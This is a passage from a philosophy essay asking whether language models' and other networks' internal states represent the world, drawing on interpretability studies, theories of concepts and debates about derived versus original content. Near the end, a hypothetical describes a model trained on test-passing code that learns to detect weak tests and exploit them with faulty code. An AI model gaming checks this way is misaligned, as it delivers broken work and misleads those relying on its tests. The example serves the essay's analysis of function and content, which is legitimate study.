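Yida Chen and colleagues tested whether models use such information about places. They trained probes to read a city's latitude and longitude from the activations of two models, then pushed the activations towards or away from the values for the city's real location. The models had to complete sentences such as "Tokyo is located in the country of". Pushing the activations away from the real location made the answers much worse, and pushing them towards it made the answers slightly better. So the encoded location, or something closely tied to it, affects what the models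 output.

These studies all find that relations among internal states match relations among things. The states for colour words are related to one another roughly as the colours are, and the states for cities roughly as the cities are on a map. According to structural-correspondence theories, this sort of match can give a set of states its content.

### Why a matching structure isn't enough

If a match between two sets of relations were enough for representation, everything would represent almost everything else, because such matches are extremely easy to find. Suppose five units in a network have activations of 0.1, 0.3, 0.4, 0.7 and 0.9. Someone can list any five rivers of different lengths from shortest to longest and pair them with the units in order. The relation "has a higher activation than" then matches "is longer than", but nobody would conclude that the units represent rivers.

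Most defenders of these theories therefore require the system to *exploit* the correspondence. Williams, drawing on Shea, divides this into two conditions. Later processing must respond to the relations among the internal states, and the system's success at its task must depend on how well those relations match relations in the world. In a rat's brain, for example, place cells are active when the rat is in particular locations, and cells for neighbouring places tend to be active together. Several models of route planning propose that the rat's brain uses these links between cells to find a short way to a goal. If it does, the rat finds its way because the links match the layout of the maze.

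Shea illustrates the condition about processing with the colour of neurons. Slight differences in hue among someone's neurons might match some relation among things around her, but nothing in her brain responds to the hue of a neuron. Language models do sometimes respond to relations among their states. Jack Merullo and colleagues studied how models answer questions about capital cities, and found that some layers add a particular vector to the state for a country. Adding the vector that turns "Poland" into "Warsaw" to the state for "China" tends to produce "Beijing". Adding the vector had no effect in 37 per cent of cases, but the results suggest that the relation between the state for a country and the state for its capital affects the model's processing.

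The condition about success is harder to meet. Distances between patterns of activity in a frog's brain might happen to match distances between asteroids in another galaxy, but the match would not help explain how the frog catches flies. For a language model that only receives and produces text, the question is whether any match with things outside text helps explain its success.

Emily Bender and Alexander Koller (2020) give a well-known reason to think that the internal states of language models don't represent the world. In their thought experiment, two people on separate islands send each other messages by telegraph, and a clever octopus taps the cable. It learns which signals tend to follow which, until it can cut the cable and reply in place of one of the people. It can send a suitable reply to a message about coconuts, but it has never come across a coconut and can't connect the signal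 to one. Bender and Koller were asking about understanding language rather than having content, but a similar worry applies to internal states. Williams adds that words are only loosely linked to things, because people often talk about what is absent, past, possible or fictional. Someone's use of the word "coconut", for example, is poor evidence that there is a coconut nearby.

### The structure of the facts and the structure of the text

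The match between a model's states and the colours might therefore be a by-product of exploiting patterns in text. People use "turquoise" and "teal" in similar sentences because the colours look alike, so patterns in the use of colour words match relations among the colours. A model that succeeded by exploiting those patterns would have states that also matched the colours, but the match with the colours would not explain its success.

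We have to know what counts as success to decide between these explanations. Williams imagines that Poland moves its capital to Kraków and that few people have heard about it. A model that still answers "Warsaw" has failed if its task is to name the capital but succeeded if its task is to give the most likely next word. Williams identifies the task by what the model's training selected for, so the task is different for a model that developers have fine-tuned for truthfulness.

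But even a model whose only task is prediction might have states about the facts. Suppose it has to continue a text by someone who is bad at geography. Williams points out that it could represent the real capitals and use them to work out a plausible mistake. It could also predict the mistake directly from the preceding words, without representing the capitals. So the task limits what the model's states could be about, but it doesn't determine which structure the model relies on.

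Williams proposes an experiment that could test whether a language model's internal states represent the world or only text. It needs cases in which the facts differ from the most common patterns in text. For example, texts probably mention Australia more often with Sydney than with Canberra, and Nigeria more often with Lagos than with Abuja, though Canberra and Abuja are the capitals. Researchers could adjust the relations among a model's states to match either the real capitals or the most common pairings in text more closely, then see which adjustment improved the model's performance more. Better performance would mean giving higher probabilities to what people write if the model was trained only on prediction, or giving more true answers if developers had fine-tuned it for truthfulness.

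The study by Chen and colleagues doesn't go this far. They altered only the match with the cities' real locations, so a match with the statistics of place names might have had an even larger effect. They also counted true answers as successes, although their models had not been trained on human feedback. Williams's experiment might give different answers for different parts of a model. An early layer might use the match with real capitals and a later one the match with common phrases. The model would then represent the cities in the early layer and the text in the later one.

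Such experiments may still seem not to show that a state has content, because *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis* requires a system's operations to respond to what the state is about, not just to where it lies in a statistical or syntactic space. The more reasonable reading of this requirement is that the operations work as well as they do because the states match what they are about, which Williams's experiment tests. If the operations had to respond directly to what the states are about, nothing could meet the requirement, since the later layers of a network respond only to numbers, and neurons respond only to chemical and electrical signals.

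### One state for different words and languages

The evidence so far concerns relations among many states, but researchers have also found single features that respond to the same thing under very different descriptions. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) discusses a feature that Anthropic researchers found in Claude 3 Sonnet in 2024. The feature became active when a text named the Golden Gate Bridge and when a text only described it, for instance as "the coloured bridge in SF". It also responded to mentions of the bridge in other languages and to pictures of it.

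A network seems to store more features than it has units by overlapping them, so examining one unit at a time doesn't reveal them. Researchers instead train a second network, called a sparse autoencoder, to rewrite each pattern of activations as a combination of a few features from a very large set. They still disagree about how much the results reflect the model rather than the autoencoder.

The Anthropic researchers checked that the feature didn't represent bridges or famous landmarks in general. Other bridges activated it weakly, and the Golden Gate Bridge activated it most strongly. When the researchers artificially increased the feature's activity, the model brought almost every conversation round to the bridge. For example, it named the Golden Gate Bridge when asked for the highest-calorie food at McDonald's.

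Beckmann and Queloz call this ability "same-tracking", a term they take from Ruth Millikan. The comparison with perceptual constancy is natural, though not theirs, because an English description, a Chinese one and a photograph have almost nothing in common as proximal stimuli. Pictures are especially useful evidence, because a state that responds to them in the same way as it does to descriptions can't be only about a particular set of words.

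The analogy is weaker where Burge's account is most specific. Formation principles fit geometry that holds whatever people think about it, but the English and Chinese names of the bridge go together only because of how people use them. A perceptual state also singles out a thing that is affecting the perceiver now, whereas the feature responds when a text merely mentions the bridge, even if the text is a novel or the writer is on another continent. In this respect the feature is more like a thought about the bridge than a perception of it, and Beckmann and Queloz compare such features to concepts.

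The feature's stability across languages also doesn't show whether it represents the bridge or what people say about it. Writers in many languages say similar things about the bridge, so a state that tracked the topic of a text would be just as stable. According to Beckmann and Queloz, training leads a model to distinguish two bridges only if the distinction helps it predict tokens. A useful test would again need a case in which people are often wrong. Lisbon has a red suspension bridge that looks much like the Golden Gate. Suppose many photographs of it in the training data were captioned as the Golden Gate. The feature would respond strongly to these photographs if it followed the captions, but weakly, as it does to other bridges, if it followed the bridge itself.

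### Do different models converge on one reality?

Internal states can also be similar across models. According to the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, large networks all approximate one underlying reality. If so, language models represent the world and not only text. Huh and colleagues found that networks organise their inputs more similarly as they become larger and more capable, even when some of the networks work with images and others with text. If an image model and a language model both place dogs close to wolves and far from tables, the dogs, wolves and tables themselves seem to explain the agreement, rather than pixels or words.

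This is the best argument for the hypothesis, but the agreement may have another explanation. The same people take photographs and write sentences, and they choose to record the same things, so both kinds of data reflect human interests and ways of classifying as well as the world. Landau and Keren distinguish a modest version of the hypothesis, that the models approach a shared statistical model of whatever generates their data, from the stronger claim that the models are discovering the structure of reality. The measurements support at most the modest version, although Huh and colleagues encourage the stronger one by comparing their hypothesis to convergent realism, the view that successful scientific theories gradually reveal how the world is.

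They may not fully support even that, given Gröger and colleagues' correction for chance matches. Landau and Keren report that Gröger and colleagues instead draw an "Aristotelian" conclusion, that models may converge on local structures that matter for their tasks without converging on a single picture of reality.

Even perfect agreement between models would be only another structural correspondence, and wouldn't show that either network exploits the structure they share. Landau and Keren suggest asking instead what the activations do for a model in a particular task. For dogs, wolves and tables, researchers could disturb the arrangement that a language model shares with an image model and check whether the language model gets worse at identifying which animals look alike. The most informative questions would be about animals whose resemblance people commonly misdescribe.

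## Do current AI systems lack concepts?

Debates about nonconceptual content in machines usually start from the assumption that the machines have no concepts. That assumption is safe for an image classifier, but a language model can write about boots, Norway and justice, and some of its internal states work rather like concepts. If they are concepts, even a conceptualist could accept that the model represents the world, and rejecting conceptualism would matter much less for language models than for vision networks.

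### What it takes to have a concept

Using the word "boot" correctly isn't enough to have the concept, because a system might produce the right sentences without any state that is about boots. Evans's generality constraint applies to thoughts rather than sentences. A system that meets it can recombine the components of its thoughts. For example, 20 things and 30 properties combine into 600 thoughts like "the boot is wet". A system with a separate state for each thought would need 600 states, while one that recombines components needs only 50, one for each thing and each property.

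Elisabeth Camp points out that a system can meet the constraint more or less fully. An animal that has seen green fruit and a blue insect may be able to represent a blue fruit, but only when it sees one. It meets the constraint more fully if it can combine the components without seeing such a thing, as the camper does when she wonders in her kitchen whether her boots are still wet. It also has to be able to use the combined representation. An animal's thoughts about fruit are limited if it represents blue things as bitter and a fruit as blue but never infers that the fruit is bitter.

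Burge requires that concepts can attribute properties without singling anything out. In *Origins of Objectivity*, he describes this as a capacity for "pure attributions". The camper makes one when she thinks, with no scorpion around, that scorpions are venomous.

An image classifier fails both tests. It has a label for scorpions but can't combine it with another label to form a thought, and it does nothing unless someone gives it a picture. By contrast, a text-only language model never perceives a particular scorpion, but it readily completes "Scorpions are" with "arachnids", which at least looks like a pure attribution. It might just be repeating a familiar phrase, so we need to know how its internal states work.

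### Content from relations among concepts

Evans and Burge say what concepts must be able to do, but not what gives a concept its content. On conceptual-role theories, the content comes largely from the concept's relations to other concepts. Piantadosi and Hill (2022) apply this view to language models in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, using the example of a postage stamp. A stamp could be made of glass, be larger than a house or exist only online, so nobody has in mind everything the term could apply to. All of these would count as stamps roughly because people pay for them and attach them to letters to have the letters delivered. The concept of a stamp therefore depends on the concepts of payment, letters and delivery.

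If this is right, a language model acquires part of the concept once its internal states relate stamps to letters and delivery in the right way. Piantadosi and Hill think a model can learn such relations from text alone, because people used their concepts to write it. They compare this to working out a theory of gravity from measurements of the moon's movements. They also cite work that matched the words of two languages using only the relations among words within each language.

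However, relations alone don't always determine what a system represents. Force equals mass times acceleration, and voltage equals current times resistance. A system that had learned only that one quantity is the product of two others could be representing either law. Piantadosi and Hill could answer that force has many other relations, such as those to pushing and weight, and that a large enough network of concepts would fit only one subject. But if every relation counts, learning one new fact about stamps changes the concept of a stamp and every concept connected with it. Piantadosi and Hill accept that concepts change gradually in this way, as the concept of water did when people discovered its chemical composition.

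The theory also has to explain accuracy. *The Philosophy of Language Models* notes that it is hard to derive truth conditions from relations among symbols, and that Ned Block's version of the theory included relations to sensory input and behaviour. *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) argues that even theories that base meaning on inference need some interaction with the world, such as the link between seeing a cat and saying "this is a cat". Piantadosi and Hill treat reference as one part of a concept's role, important for some concepts and not for others.

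Conceptual role therefore explains how a model's concepts differ from one another more convincingly than it explains what they are about. It also makes the question testable. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports Ellie Pavlick's similar view that researchers should settle the question by studying the models' representations, not by thought experiment alone.

### Evidence of recombination

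In 1988, Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn argued that neural networks either fail to explain why thoughts are systematically related or succeed only by implementing a traditional symbolic system. This is hard to test on an ordinary language model because its training text contains almost every kind of sentence. According to *The Philosophy of Language Models*, researchers therefore train networks on artificial data that omit certain combinations. For example, a word may appear only as a subject in training and then as an object in the test.

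Standard transformers, the type of network behind most language models, are almost perfect at putting familiar words into familiar structures. In 2022, Yuekun Yao and Alexander Koller found that these networks failed almost completely on sentences with new structures, such as a longer chain of phrases like "the boot in the bag on the chair". Researchers later traced some of these failures to quirks in the test's notation for sentence meanings. The networks did significantly better without those quirks.

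These failures matter less for the generality constraint than they may seem to. Moving from "the boot is wet" to "the boot is torn" means putting a familiar word into a familiar structure, which the networks do well. A system could meet Evans's constraint and still be unable to follow a sentence with six nested phrases, which many people can't follow either.

In 2023, Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni trained a transformer on many small artificial languages, each of which it had to infer from a few examples. It matched people's accuracy on new instructions and made similar mistakes. But critics, most recently Woydt and colleagues in 2025, found that it failed on trivial variations and that its success depended on arbitrary choices, such as which label had which meaning. The choice of labels shouldn't affect a system that really recombines components.

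Studies of how models combine information are more encouraging. Suppose a text says that the boot is wet and the towel is torn. A model has to keep track of which property belongs to which thing. Jiahai Feng and Jacob Steinhardt found that, on tasks like this, language models add the same vector, or tag, to the internal states for a thing and its property. If *s* and *t* are two tags, the model in effect stores boot + *s*, wet + *s*, towel + *t* and torn + *t*. Swapping the tags on the two properties should make the model answer that the boot is torn. This is very close to what Evans required, because the same components are available for either thought. In 2025, other researchers found circuits in small transformers, groups of components that work together to store and retrieve the values of variables.

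Language models therefore seem to meet the weaker version of the constraint, at least on the tasks researchers have examined. They may also partly meet the stronger one. If a user describes a painful rash, a chatbot can ask questions that test for shingles, which the user never mentioned. The chatbot still needs a prompt to begin, but the ideas it combines go beyond those in the prompt.

### Two kinds of computation

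A system that can recombine its representations may still process each combination differently. Shea (2021) argues in *Moving beyond content-specific computation in artificial neural networks* that this difference in processing is more fundamental than the structure of the representations.

Someone who hears that Fido is a dog may infer directly that Fido barks. Shea calls this step content-specific because it is reliable only because dogs bark, and it doesn't carry over to parrots. The step from "All sparrows fly" and "Abe is a sparrow" to "Abe flies" is non-content-specific, since it works equally well if we replace sparrows with meerkats and flying with being skittish. Shea thinks concepts are so useful because the same concept can take part in both kinds of step. For example, a person's concept of a dog is connected to what dogs look like, but she can also use it in an argument whose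 form has nothing to do with dogs.

Shea counts the processing in a basic deep network as content-specific. Training teaches an image classifier which pictures should produce the label "train", but almost nothing follows from this about which should produce "cherry". Every layer of the network performs the same kind of multiplication and addition, but Shea replies that this uniformity exists only at a level below the representations. The representations are patterns across many units, and the network treats different patterns differently. He allows exceptions, including networks that use one general procedure to compare a new situation with every stored memory. He also cites evidence that some parts of transformers do relatively general jobs, such as tracking which words refer to the same thing.

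Research since then has found clearer exceptions. Beckmann and Queloz describe the induction head, a circuit that completes repeated sequences. Suppose a text contains "Michael Jordan" and later "Michael" again. One component has already marked "Jordan" as the word that followed "Michael", and a second component finds the marked word and raises the probability that it comes next. The circuit works just as well on random tokens, so it doesn't depend on an association between Michael and Jordan. But it only copies a word, which is much simpler than drawing a conclusion.

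Neel Nanda and colleagues trained a small network to add numbers modulo 113, in which the count returns to zero after 112, so 55 + 71 is 13, not 126. At first the network memorised its examples and did badly on new ones. After about 10,000 passes through the examples, its accuracy on new sums rose to nearly 100 per cent. It had turned each number into an angle, and it added numbers by adding their angles. One step is 360/113, or about 3.2 degrees, so turning 55 steps and then 71 more ends at the same place as turning 13.

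The network gives each possible answer *c* a score that depends on cos(2π*k*(*a* + *b* − *c*)/113), where *k* is the speed at which a given circle turns. With *k* = 1, the right answer scores 1 and its neighbours score 0.998, which is too close to be useful. The network therefore combines five circles with different values of *k*, and only the right answer scores highly on all of them. This procedure is general across numbers, covering all 12,769 possible sums, but useless for anything else, so Shea's distinction seems to come in degrees.

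The evidence on logical reasoning is mixed. Beckmann and Queloz report that researchers have found a circuit in language models that correctly follows the form of a syllogism, but that other mechanisms, which respond to the syllogism's subject matter, often override this circuit. For example, a model is less likely to accept a valid argument that some apples are institutions than one that all apples are fruits. This doesn't show that the models lack concepts, because people's reasoning also depends on whether they find the conclusion plausible. Piantadosi and Hill cite evidence that larger models resemble people more closely in this respect.

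### Concept-like features and their formats

Beckmann and Queloz base their comparison between human concepts and features, such as the one for the Golden Gate Bridge, partly on how the features connect to each other. In their simplified example, one layer's weights turn activity in the bridge feature into activity in features for being in San Francisco and for having opened in 1937. They distinguish such factual connections from those that help define a concept, such as the one between being a cat and being a mammal. Other features are quite abstract, such as one in Claude 3 Sonnet that became active for trains, ferries, tunnels and even wormholes.

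A plausible label for a feature is weak evidence by itself that a model has the concept. Researchers find most such features with sparse autoencoders, which can split one feature into several or merge parts of different ones. Heap and colleagues reported in 2025 that these tools can produce interpretable results even for transformers with random weights. Changing a feature's activity is a better test, but increasing the bridge feature's activity mostly just kept the model talking about the bridge. A concept should make a specific contribution to each thought that contains it. Researchers could test for this by replacing the state for "boot" with the state for "towel" partway through a model's processing, then checking whether the model draws the right conclusions about a wet towel.

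There may be no single answer for a whole model, because its representations come in several formats. Mallory, in *Formats of representation in large language models*, distinguishes three:

- In a nominal format, the relations among the representations mean nothing. For example, if the token for "boot" is number 4,812 and the next number stands for "violin", this doesn't make boots similar to violins.
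- In an analogue format, relations among the representations mirror relations among the things represented.
- A representation is structural only if the system also computes with those relations.

Attention, the operation by which a transformer relates one token to others, makes such computation possible. It takes two vectors, multiplies their matching entries and adds the results. For example, the vectors (1, 2) and (3, 1) give 5, while (1, 2) and (−2, 1) give 0. Later steps can use this number as a measure of the relation between the two states. Mallory contrasts this with older recurrent networks, which compress what they have processed into one vector and have no operation for comparing the words in it.

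A feature that the model can combine with many others is a natural candidate for a concept. A set of distances among activations is more like a map, which is a poor model for pure attribution. So one network could contain both concept-like and nonconceptual representations, as Burge thinks people do.

### Sharing concepts through language

Even if a model has concept-like states, they may not be human concepts. The strongest argument that they could be relies on social externalism, the view that the content of someone's concept depends partly on how other people use the word for it. In Burge's 1979 example, a man believes that he has arthritis in his thigh. Arthritis affects only joints, so he is wrong, but his belief is still about arthritis because he relies on others for the meaning of the word and would accept a correction.

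A user might tell a medical chatbot that they have a red rash. To give good advice, the chatbot needs a state that tracks the condition of the user's skin, not just which words are likely to come next. Suppose it can also combine this state with others, to represent a rash on the calf or a swelling on the arm, and changes its use of "rash" when experts correct it. It then meets the conditions under which the man has the concept of arthritis, even though it has never seen or felt a rash. It learns about rashes from what people report, much as someone who can't recognise a curlew's call may learn that one is nearby from a friend who hears it.

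Concepts of pain and colour are the hardest case, since perhaps only someone who has had the right experiences can have them. But Helen Keller, who was deaf and blind from infancy, learned English, earned a degree and wrote books, and it would be strange to say that she couldn't understand the word "red". Her case shows that a person can have such concepts without some of the senses, but she still had touch, taste and smell, so it doesn't show that a system with no senses could.

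The argument also assumes that the chatbot's states have the function of tracking rashes, and merely using a text predictor for diagnosis doesn't give them that function. Today's chatbots are language models that developers have trained further, so the two are less distinct on this point than they once seemed. Whether a chatbot shares our concept of a rash depends on what that further training rewarded.

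### Concepts without perception

In Burge's account, perception comes first and thought builds on it. He thinks some animals without language make deductive inferences, so in his view thought can develop from perception before language does. Language models seem to reverse this order. They can recombine components, apply some general procedures and attribute properties to things that aren't present, although a model trained only on text has no perceptual constancies. Many current models also accept pictures, but the evidence that they have constancies is patchy, and their concept-like organisation doesn't appear to depend on them.

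A counterexample to Burge would be a system without perception whose states both work like concepts and represent the world. These models aren't yet a counterexample, because the evidence for the two properties comes mostly from different models and tasks. The tag experiments show recombination, but not that the "boot" state is about boots. Human perception also still comes first in the causal history, because people who could see boots wrote the sentences the model learned from. The models do show that something organised like a set of concepts can develop in a system that never went through a perceptual stage.

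A defender of Burge could reply that the organisation isn't conceptual, because the model has never singled out a particular boot. But Burge's test for concepts is pure attribution, which doesn't require singling anything out. The defender would have to add that a system can detach an attribute from the present context only if it first used the attribute in perception. This is plausible for animals, because their attributes come from perception. But for a system that acquired its states in another way, this claim assumes what the defender needs to show.

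Some of the organisation may be conceptual without matching any human concept. Beckmann and Queloz say that some of a model's features do not correspond to human concepts, and that models often solve a problem by several crude methods at once. To add 36 and 59, Claude 3.5 uses one mechanism that places the sum at around 92 and others that work out its final digits. Together they give 95, but none of them works like the addition children learn. The talk *How would we know if a machine "has concepts"?* (2026) suggests that current models succeed and fail in patterns unlike those of any natural intelligence.

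An unfamiliar feature can still be meaningful. Piantadosi and Hill give the example of the category "topics of conversation with Wilma", which contains prime numbers and apples because Wilma is a number theorist who grew up on an apple farm. A researcher who didn't know this and found a feature that responded to both might dismiss it as noise. We may lack the concept that specifies such a feature's content, whereas with an infant's perception we have the concepts and the infant lacks them.

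But our inability to interpret a feature is no evidence that it has content. The feature could be a product of the autoencoder, or a statistical shortcut that isn't about anything. To show that it has unfamiliar content, researchers would have to describe what it responds to, even if the description is awkward, and show that the model does better when the feature responds correctly and worse when it doesn't. Until they do, the evidence supports only the conclusion that image classifiers lack concepts and that language models have some of the organisation that concepts require, with divisions that probably match ours only in part.

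## Is a machine's content its own or borrowed from people?

Suppose researchers show that a feature in a language model tracks boots, and that the model does better when the feature is right about them. A sceptic can still say that "right" and "better" are people's standards and that the model has none of its own. On this view, the model's states are about boots only in the way the word "boot" is. They have derived content, which comes from the people who built or use the model.

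### The Chinese Room

Searle (1980) gives the best-known argument for this sort of scepticism in *Minds, Brains, and Programs*. His target was a program by Roger Schank that answered questions about simple stories. In one story, a man's hamburger arrives burnt and he storms out of the restaurant without paying. The program could answer that he did not eat the hamburger, although the story doesn't say so.

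Searle imagines doing a computer program's job himself. He sits in a locked room, and people pass him stories and questions in Chinese, which he can't read. He follows rules written in English for choosing which characters to send back, based only on the shapes of the ones he received. With good enough rules, his answers would be as good as a native speaker's, but he wouldn't understand a word. He has everything that a program could give a computer, so he concludes that running a program is never enough for understanding. He explains why people say that a thermostat "perceives" changes in temperature by arguing that in artefacts "we extend our own intentionality".

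Some of Searle's critics reply that the man is only part of a system that also includes the rules and the paper, and that the whole system understands Chinese. Searle answers that the man could memorise the rules and do all the work in his head. The whole system would then be inside him, but he still wouldn't understand Chinese, so Searle infers that the system wouldn't either. This inference is weak, because a part of someone can do things that she can't. The early stages of the camper's visual system seem to do this when they represent edges.

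John Haugeland, who introduced the distinction between original and derived intentionality, also thought the Chinese room argument failed. In a 2006 interview with Pagondiotis, *Intelligence and the ability to take responsibility*, he said that the man in the room only plays the part of the processor, which nobody had ever expected to understand Chinese.

Searle's Chinese Room argument is about understanding, and a state can have content without anyone understanding it. But according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument*, Searle said in 2010 he had shown that implementing a program is not enough by itself for "consciousness or intentionality". Even if that is true, networks might still have content. Burge and defenders of teleosemantics agree that a program alone isn't enough, because they think content also depends on a system's history or its relations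 to its surroundings. The Chinese Room argument doesn't show that a program with the right history and relations would lack content.

### Standards of one's own

Haugeland had a different reason for thinking machines lack original content. In a passage that Adams and Maher quote, he observes that a response can equally well be a response to any of several things. The camper's visual state, for example, responds to scorpions, plastic scorpions and certain patterns of light. It is about one of these, and can be mistaken, only if she is supposed to be recognising something in particular. If other people supply that standard, the content seems to be borrowed from them.

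Haugeland used science to explain what it is to have standards of one's own. A scientific theory rules out some experimental results, but careful experiments can produce those results anyway. This conflict matters only if someone tries to resolve it, and Haugeland said that a person who didn't "give a damn" about it couldn't be a scientist. Scientists can usually resolve it by finding a faulty measurement or adjusting a detail. When nothing works, they have to face the possibility of giving up the whole theory. Haugeland thought that at least some people must sometimes take this deeper responsibility for there to be the kind of original intentionality that, as far as we know, only humans have.

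Haugeland was confident that computers can't take responsibility in this way. A person can refuse to follow a rule, but a computer can't refuse to run whichever program has the highest priority. This comparison mixes the behavior of a whole system with the workings of its parts. A chatbot can decline a user's instruction while the computer executes every line of its code, just as a person can disobey an order while her neurons obey the laws of chemistry. But Haugeland's real requirement is that success matter to the system, and there is no agreed test for this. A refusal is poor evidence that anything matters to a chatbot, because training can produce refusals too.

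He applies his condition only to a distinctively human kind of original content. If all original content required it, infants and bees would have none. A network could fail to meet the condition and still have states that are accurate or inaccurate in the way a bee's are. To deny that networks have such states, a sceptic needs to identify something that bees have and networks lack.

### Does original content depend on consciousness?

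Consciousness is an obvious candidate for what makes content a system's own. The best argument for it is that a state's causes and effects don't seem to settle its content. Someone who has never heard of H2O can want water without wanting H2O, although the same liquid would satisfy both desires. Searle argued in later work that facts about her neurons and behaviour can't settle which way she is thinking of the liquid, and that only consciousness can. Quine raised a similar problem about rabbits. A person's behaviour may fit both rabbits and attached rabbit parts, but when she consciously thinks about a rabbit, she seems to know which she has in mind. If consciousness makes the difference, the states of a machine without it would fit many contents equally well, and people would have to choose one.

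But consciousness doesn't seem to fully settle what a state represents either. However vivid the camper's experience was, it is an open question whether her vision represented a scorpion or only a small dark object with a curled tail. She couldn't find out by paying closer attention to the experience.

The view also has trouble with unconscious perception. When people with blindsight guess colours correctly, the natural explanation is that states in their brains represent those colours. Searle could say that unconscious states have content if they could become conscious, but brain damage may prevent these states from ever becoming conscious. Some researchers suspect that blindsight involves faint conscious vision, but that wouldn't explain the colour constancy that seems to arise in a bumblebee's retina. Anyone who thinks all original content requires consciousness has to say that such states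 represent nothing and explain their success in some other way. Thoughts as precise as ours may require consciousness, but this argument gives little reason to think that simpler content does.

### Can a network correct its own errors?

Adams and Maher keep part of Haugeland's idea but don't ask whether anything matters to the system. Their condition for original content, that a system can respond to its own errors, has different consequences for different networks.

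| System | What follows an error | Does it correct itself? |
|---|---|---|
| Image classifier with frozen weights | Nothing, so it repeats the error | No |
| Network in training | A separate program changes its weights | Only if that program is part of the system |
| Language model that rewrites its code when a test fails | It tries something else, with the same weights | Yes, for as long as it has the test result |
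| Robot that learns from each failed grasp | Its weights change, and so do its later grasps | Yes |

It is hard to say whether the training program, or optimiser, is part of the system. Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever point out in *Making AI Intelligible* that programs split into smaller programs and combine into larger ones much more easily than people do, so it is less clear which thing has the content. If the system includes the optimiser, it corrects itself; if it is only the network, the optimiser corrects it from outside.

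Adams and Maher allow outsiders to play some part, as adult vervets may do when they train infants to give the right alarm calls. An infant's brain makes its own changes after a punishment, whereas an optimiser changes a network's weights directly. This difference probably doesn't matter much, because brains also contain mechanisms that strengthen and weaken the connections between neurons, and we count them as part of the animal. Engineers could similarly put the optimiser and the network into a single program.

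It matters more whether the optimiser and the network keep working together. Developers who copy only a trained model's weights to their servers leave behind the optimiser, which made the corrections. What the optimiser responds to also matters. An optimiser that uses people's labels pushes a classifier towards accuracy only where the labels are correct, just as human feedback rewards agreement with raters. We could also count the people who chose the labels as part of the system, but its standards would then come partly from them.

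The language model in the table meets the condition when it runs its code, gets an error message and fixes the fault, because the condition doesn't require lasting changes. Ordinary conversation is a less clear case, since a model may change its answer merely because a user objects. Suppose a user objects to 100 correct answers and 100 incorrect ones. A model that gives up 60 of each is responding to disapproval, while a model that gives up 5 of the correct answers and 80 of the incorrect ones is responding at least partly to its errors.

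The robot is the clearest case, because the cup itself slips when the robot misjudges the cup's width. Engineers decided what counts as a successful grasp, but people also get many of their standards from others, so this doesn't make the robot's standards borrowed in a way that ours are not.

Much simpler devices can meet the condition too. Some electronic scales correct an inaccuracy by resetting themselves when they show a few grams with nothing on them. Adams and Maher can accept this example without attributing content to a scale, since they claim only that self-correction is necessary. But this requirement has the odd consequence that if two copies of a network had the same weights and responded to a picture in the same way, only the copy with its learning program switched on could have content of its own. A system's inability to learn from errors is a weak reason to deny that it has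 content, even though the ability to do so is a good reason to attribute content to it.

### Functions that people confer

The 2026 conference paper *Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics* accepts that people supply the standard and bases a theory of content on this. A thing gets its etiological functions from its history, such as a network's training. For AI systems, the paper proposes replacing these with "deployment functions". A system has the deployment function of doing something if people design, deploy or use it to do that. A chatbot that a company deploys to answer factual questions has that function even if its developers trained it to do something else, such as predict tokens.

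The chatbot's components get their functions from what they contribute to this job. Suppose one of its states helps it answer questions about capital cities by carrying information about them. That state then has the function of carrying this information, and it misrepresents a capital when it fails to do so.

Hurshman objected in 2024 that engineers don't know how the parts of a trained network work, so their intentions can't give those parts functions. The paper answers with the example of Roman concrete, which lasts unusually well in seawater because minerals in it form tiny plates that resist cracking. Roman builders knew nothing about the plates, but they wanted concrete that would survive in the sea. According to the paper, that intention is enough to give the minerals the function of forming plates.

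The paper argues that deployment functions suit research on networks better than training history does, because researchers usually want to explain how a model performs the tasks people now use it for. The proposal also helps with the imaginary model whose random weights happen to match a trained model's, since its states could acquire content as soon as someone used it.

One consequence is that content varies with use. Suppose a company uses a model to answer factual questions, and a polling firm uses an identical copy to predict what most people would answer. In both copies, an internal state favours Sydney as the capital of Australia. That state is wrong in the first copy and may be right in the second, even though the copies are identical. This is surprising but tolerable, since a word can also mean different things in two communities.

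Unwanted behaviour is a more serious problem for deployment functions. Suppose developers rewarded a model for code that passed tests, and one of its states came to detect tests too weak to catch a fault. Researchers explaining why the model wrote faulty code would naturally say that this state represents weak tests. But nobody designs, deploys or uses the model to exploit weak tests, so it is hard to see how detecting them could be the state's deployment function, though its training history does give it that function. The paper counts predicting failures among researchers' aims, so by its own standard deployment functions can't fully replace training history.

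### Can derived content be genuine?

Content that depends on people's purposes is still real. Cappelen and Dever compare content to the value of money, which we can't find by examining the fibres of a banknote, because it depends on what people do with banknotes. A map that puts a bridge in the wrong place is inaccurate, even though its symbols mean something only because of people. If a chatbot's states had content of this kind, they too could be accurate or inaccurate.

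A network's states would also get less of their content from people than a map's symbols do. A mapmaker decides what each symbol stands for, but nobody decides this for a network's states. On the deployment account, people supply the network's purpose, while its workings and its relations to the world determine what each state tracks in serving that purpose. A guide dog is similar in that her trainers decide her task, but she sees the kerb for herself. However, the dog could see before anyone trained her, whereas a network that nobody had ever designed or used for anything would have no content on this account.

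Derived content can't explain how content first came to exist. This limitation matters to philosophers who hope machines will show how content arises in a world without minds, but not to someone who only wants to know whether a chatbot's states can misrepresent Australia.

### The meaning of what a model writes

Whether a language model's sentences are meaningful is a separate question from whether its internal states represent anything outside text. "Boot" was a word for boots long before the model existed, so the model's sentences might be meaningful even if its internal states don't represent anything outside text. Conversely, VGGT may represent depth, although it doesn't produce sentences.

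Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, argue that words mean something on a particular occasion only if whoever produces them has the right intentions, and that language models lack them. In their example, Sita says "A bat is stuck in the window" because she thinks she sees the animal. Everyone else can see that it is a piece of sports equipment and takes her to mean that. Most people would still judge her statement false, so "bat" must have meant what she intended.

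They extend this to all words. Any string of letters could have countless meanings in countless possible languages, and something has to connect a speaker to one of those languages. "There is something in the boot", for example, may be about a car if the speaker is using British English, but not Canadian English. The required intentions can be very simple, and it is enough that Sita's concept of the animal leads her to say "bat".

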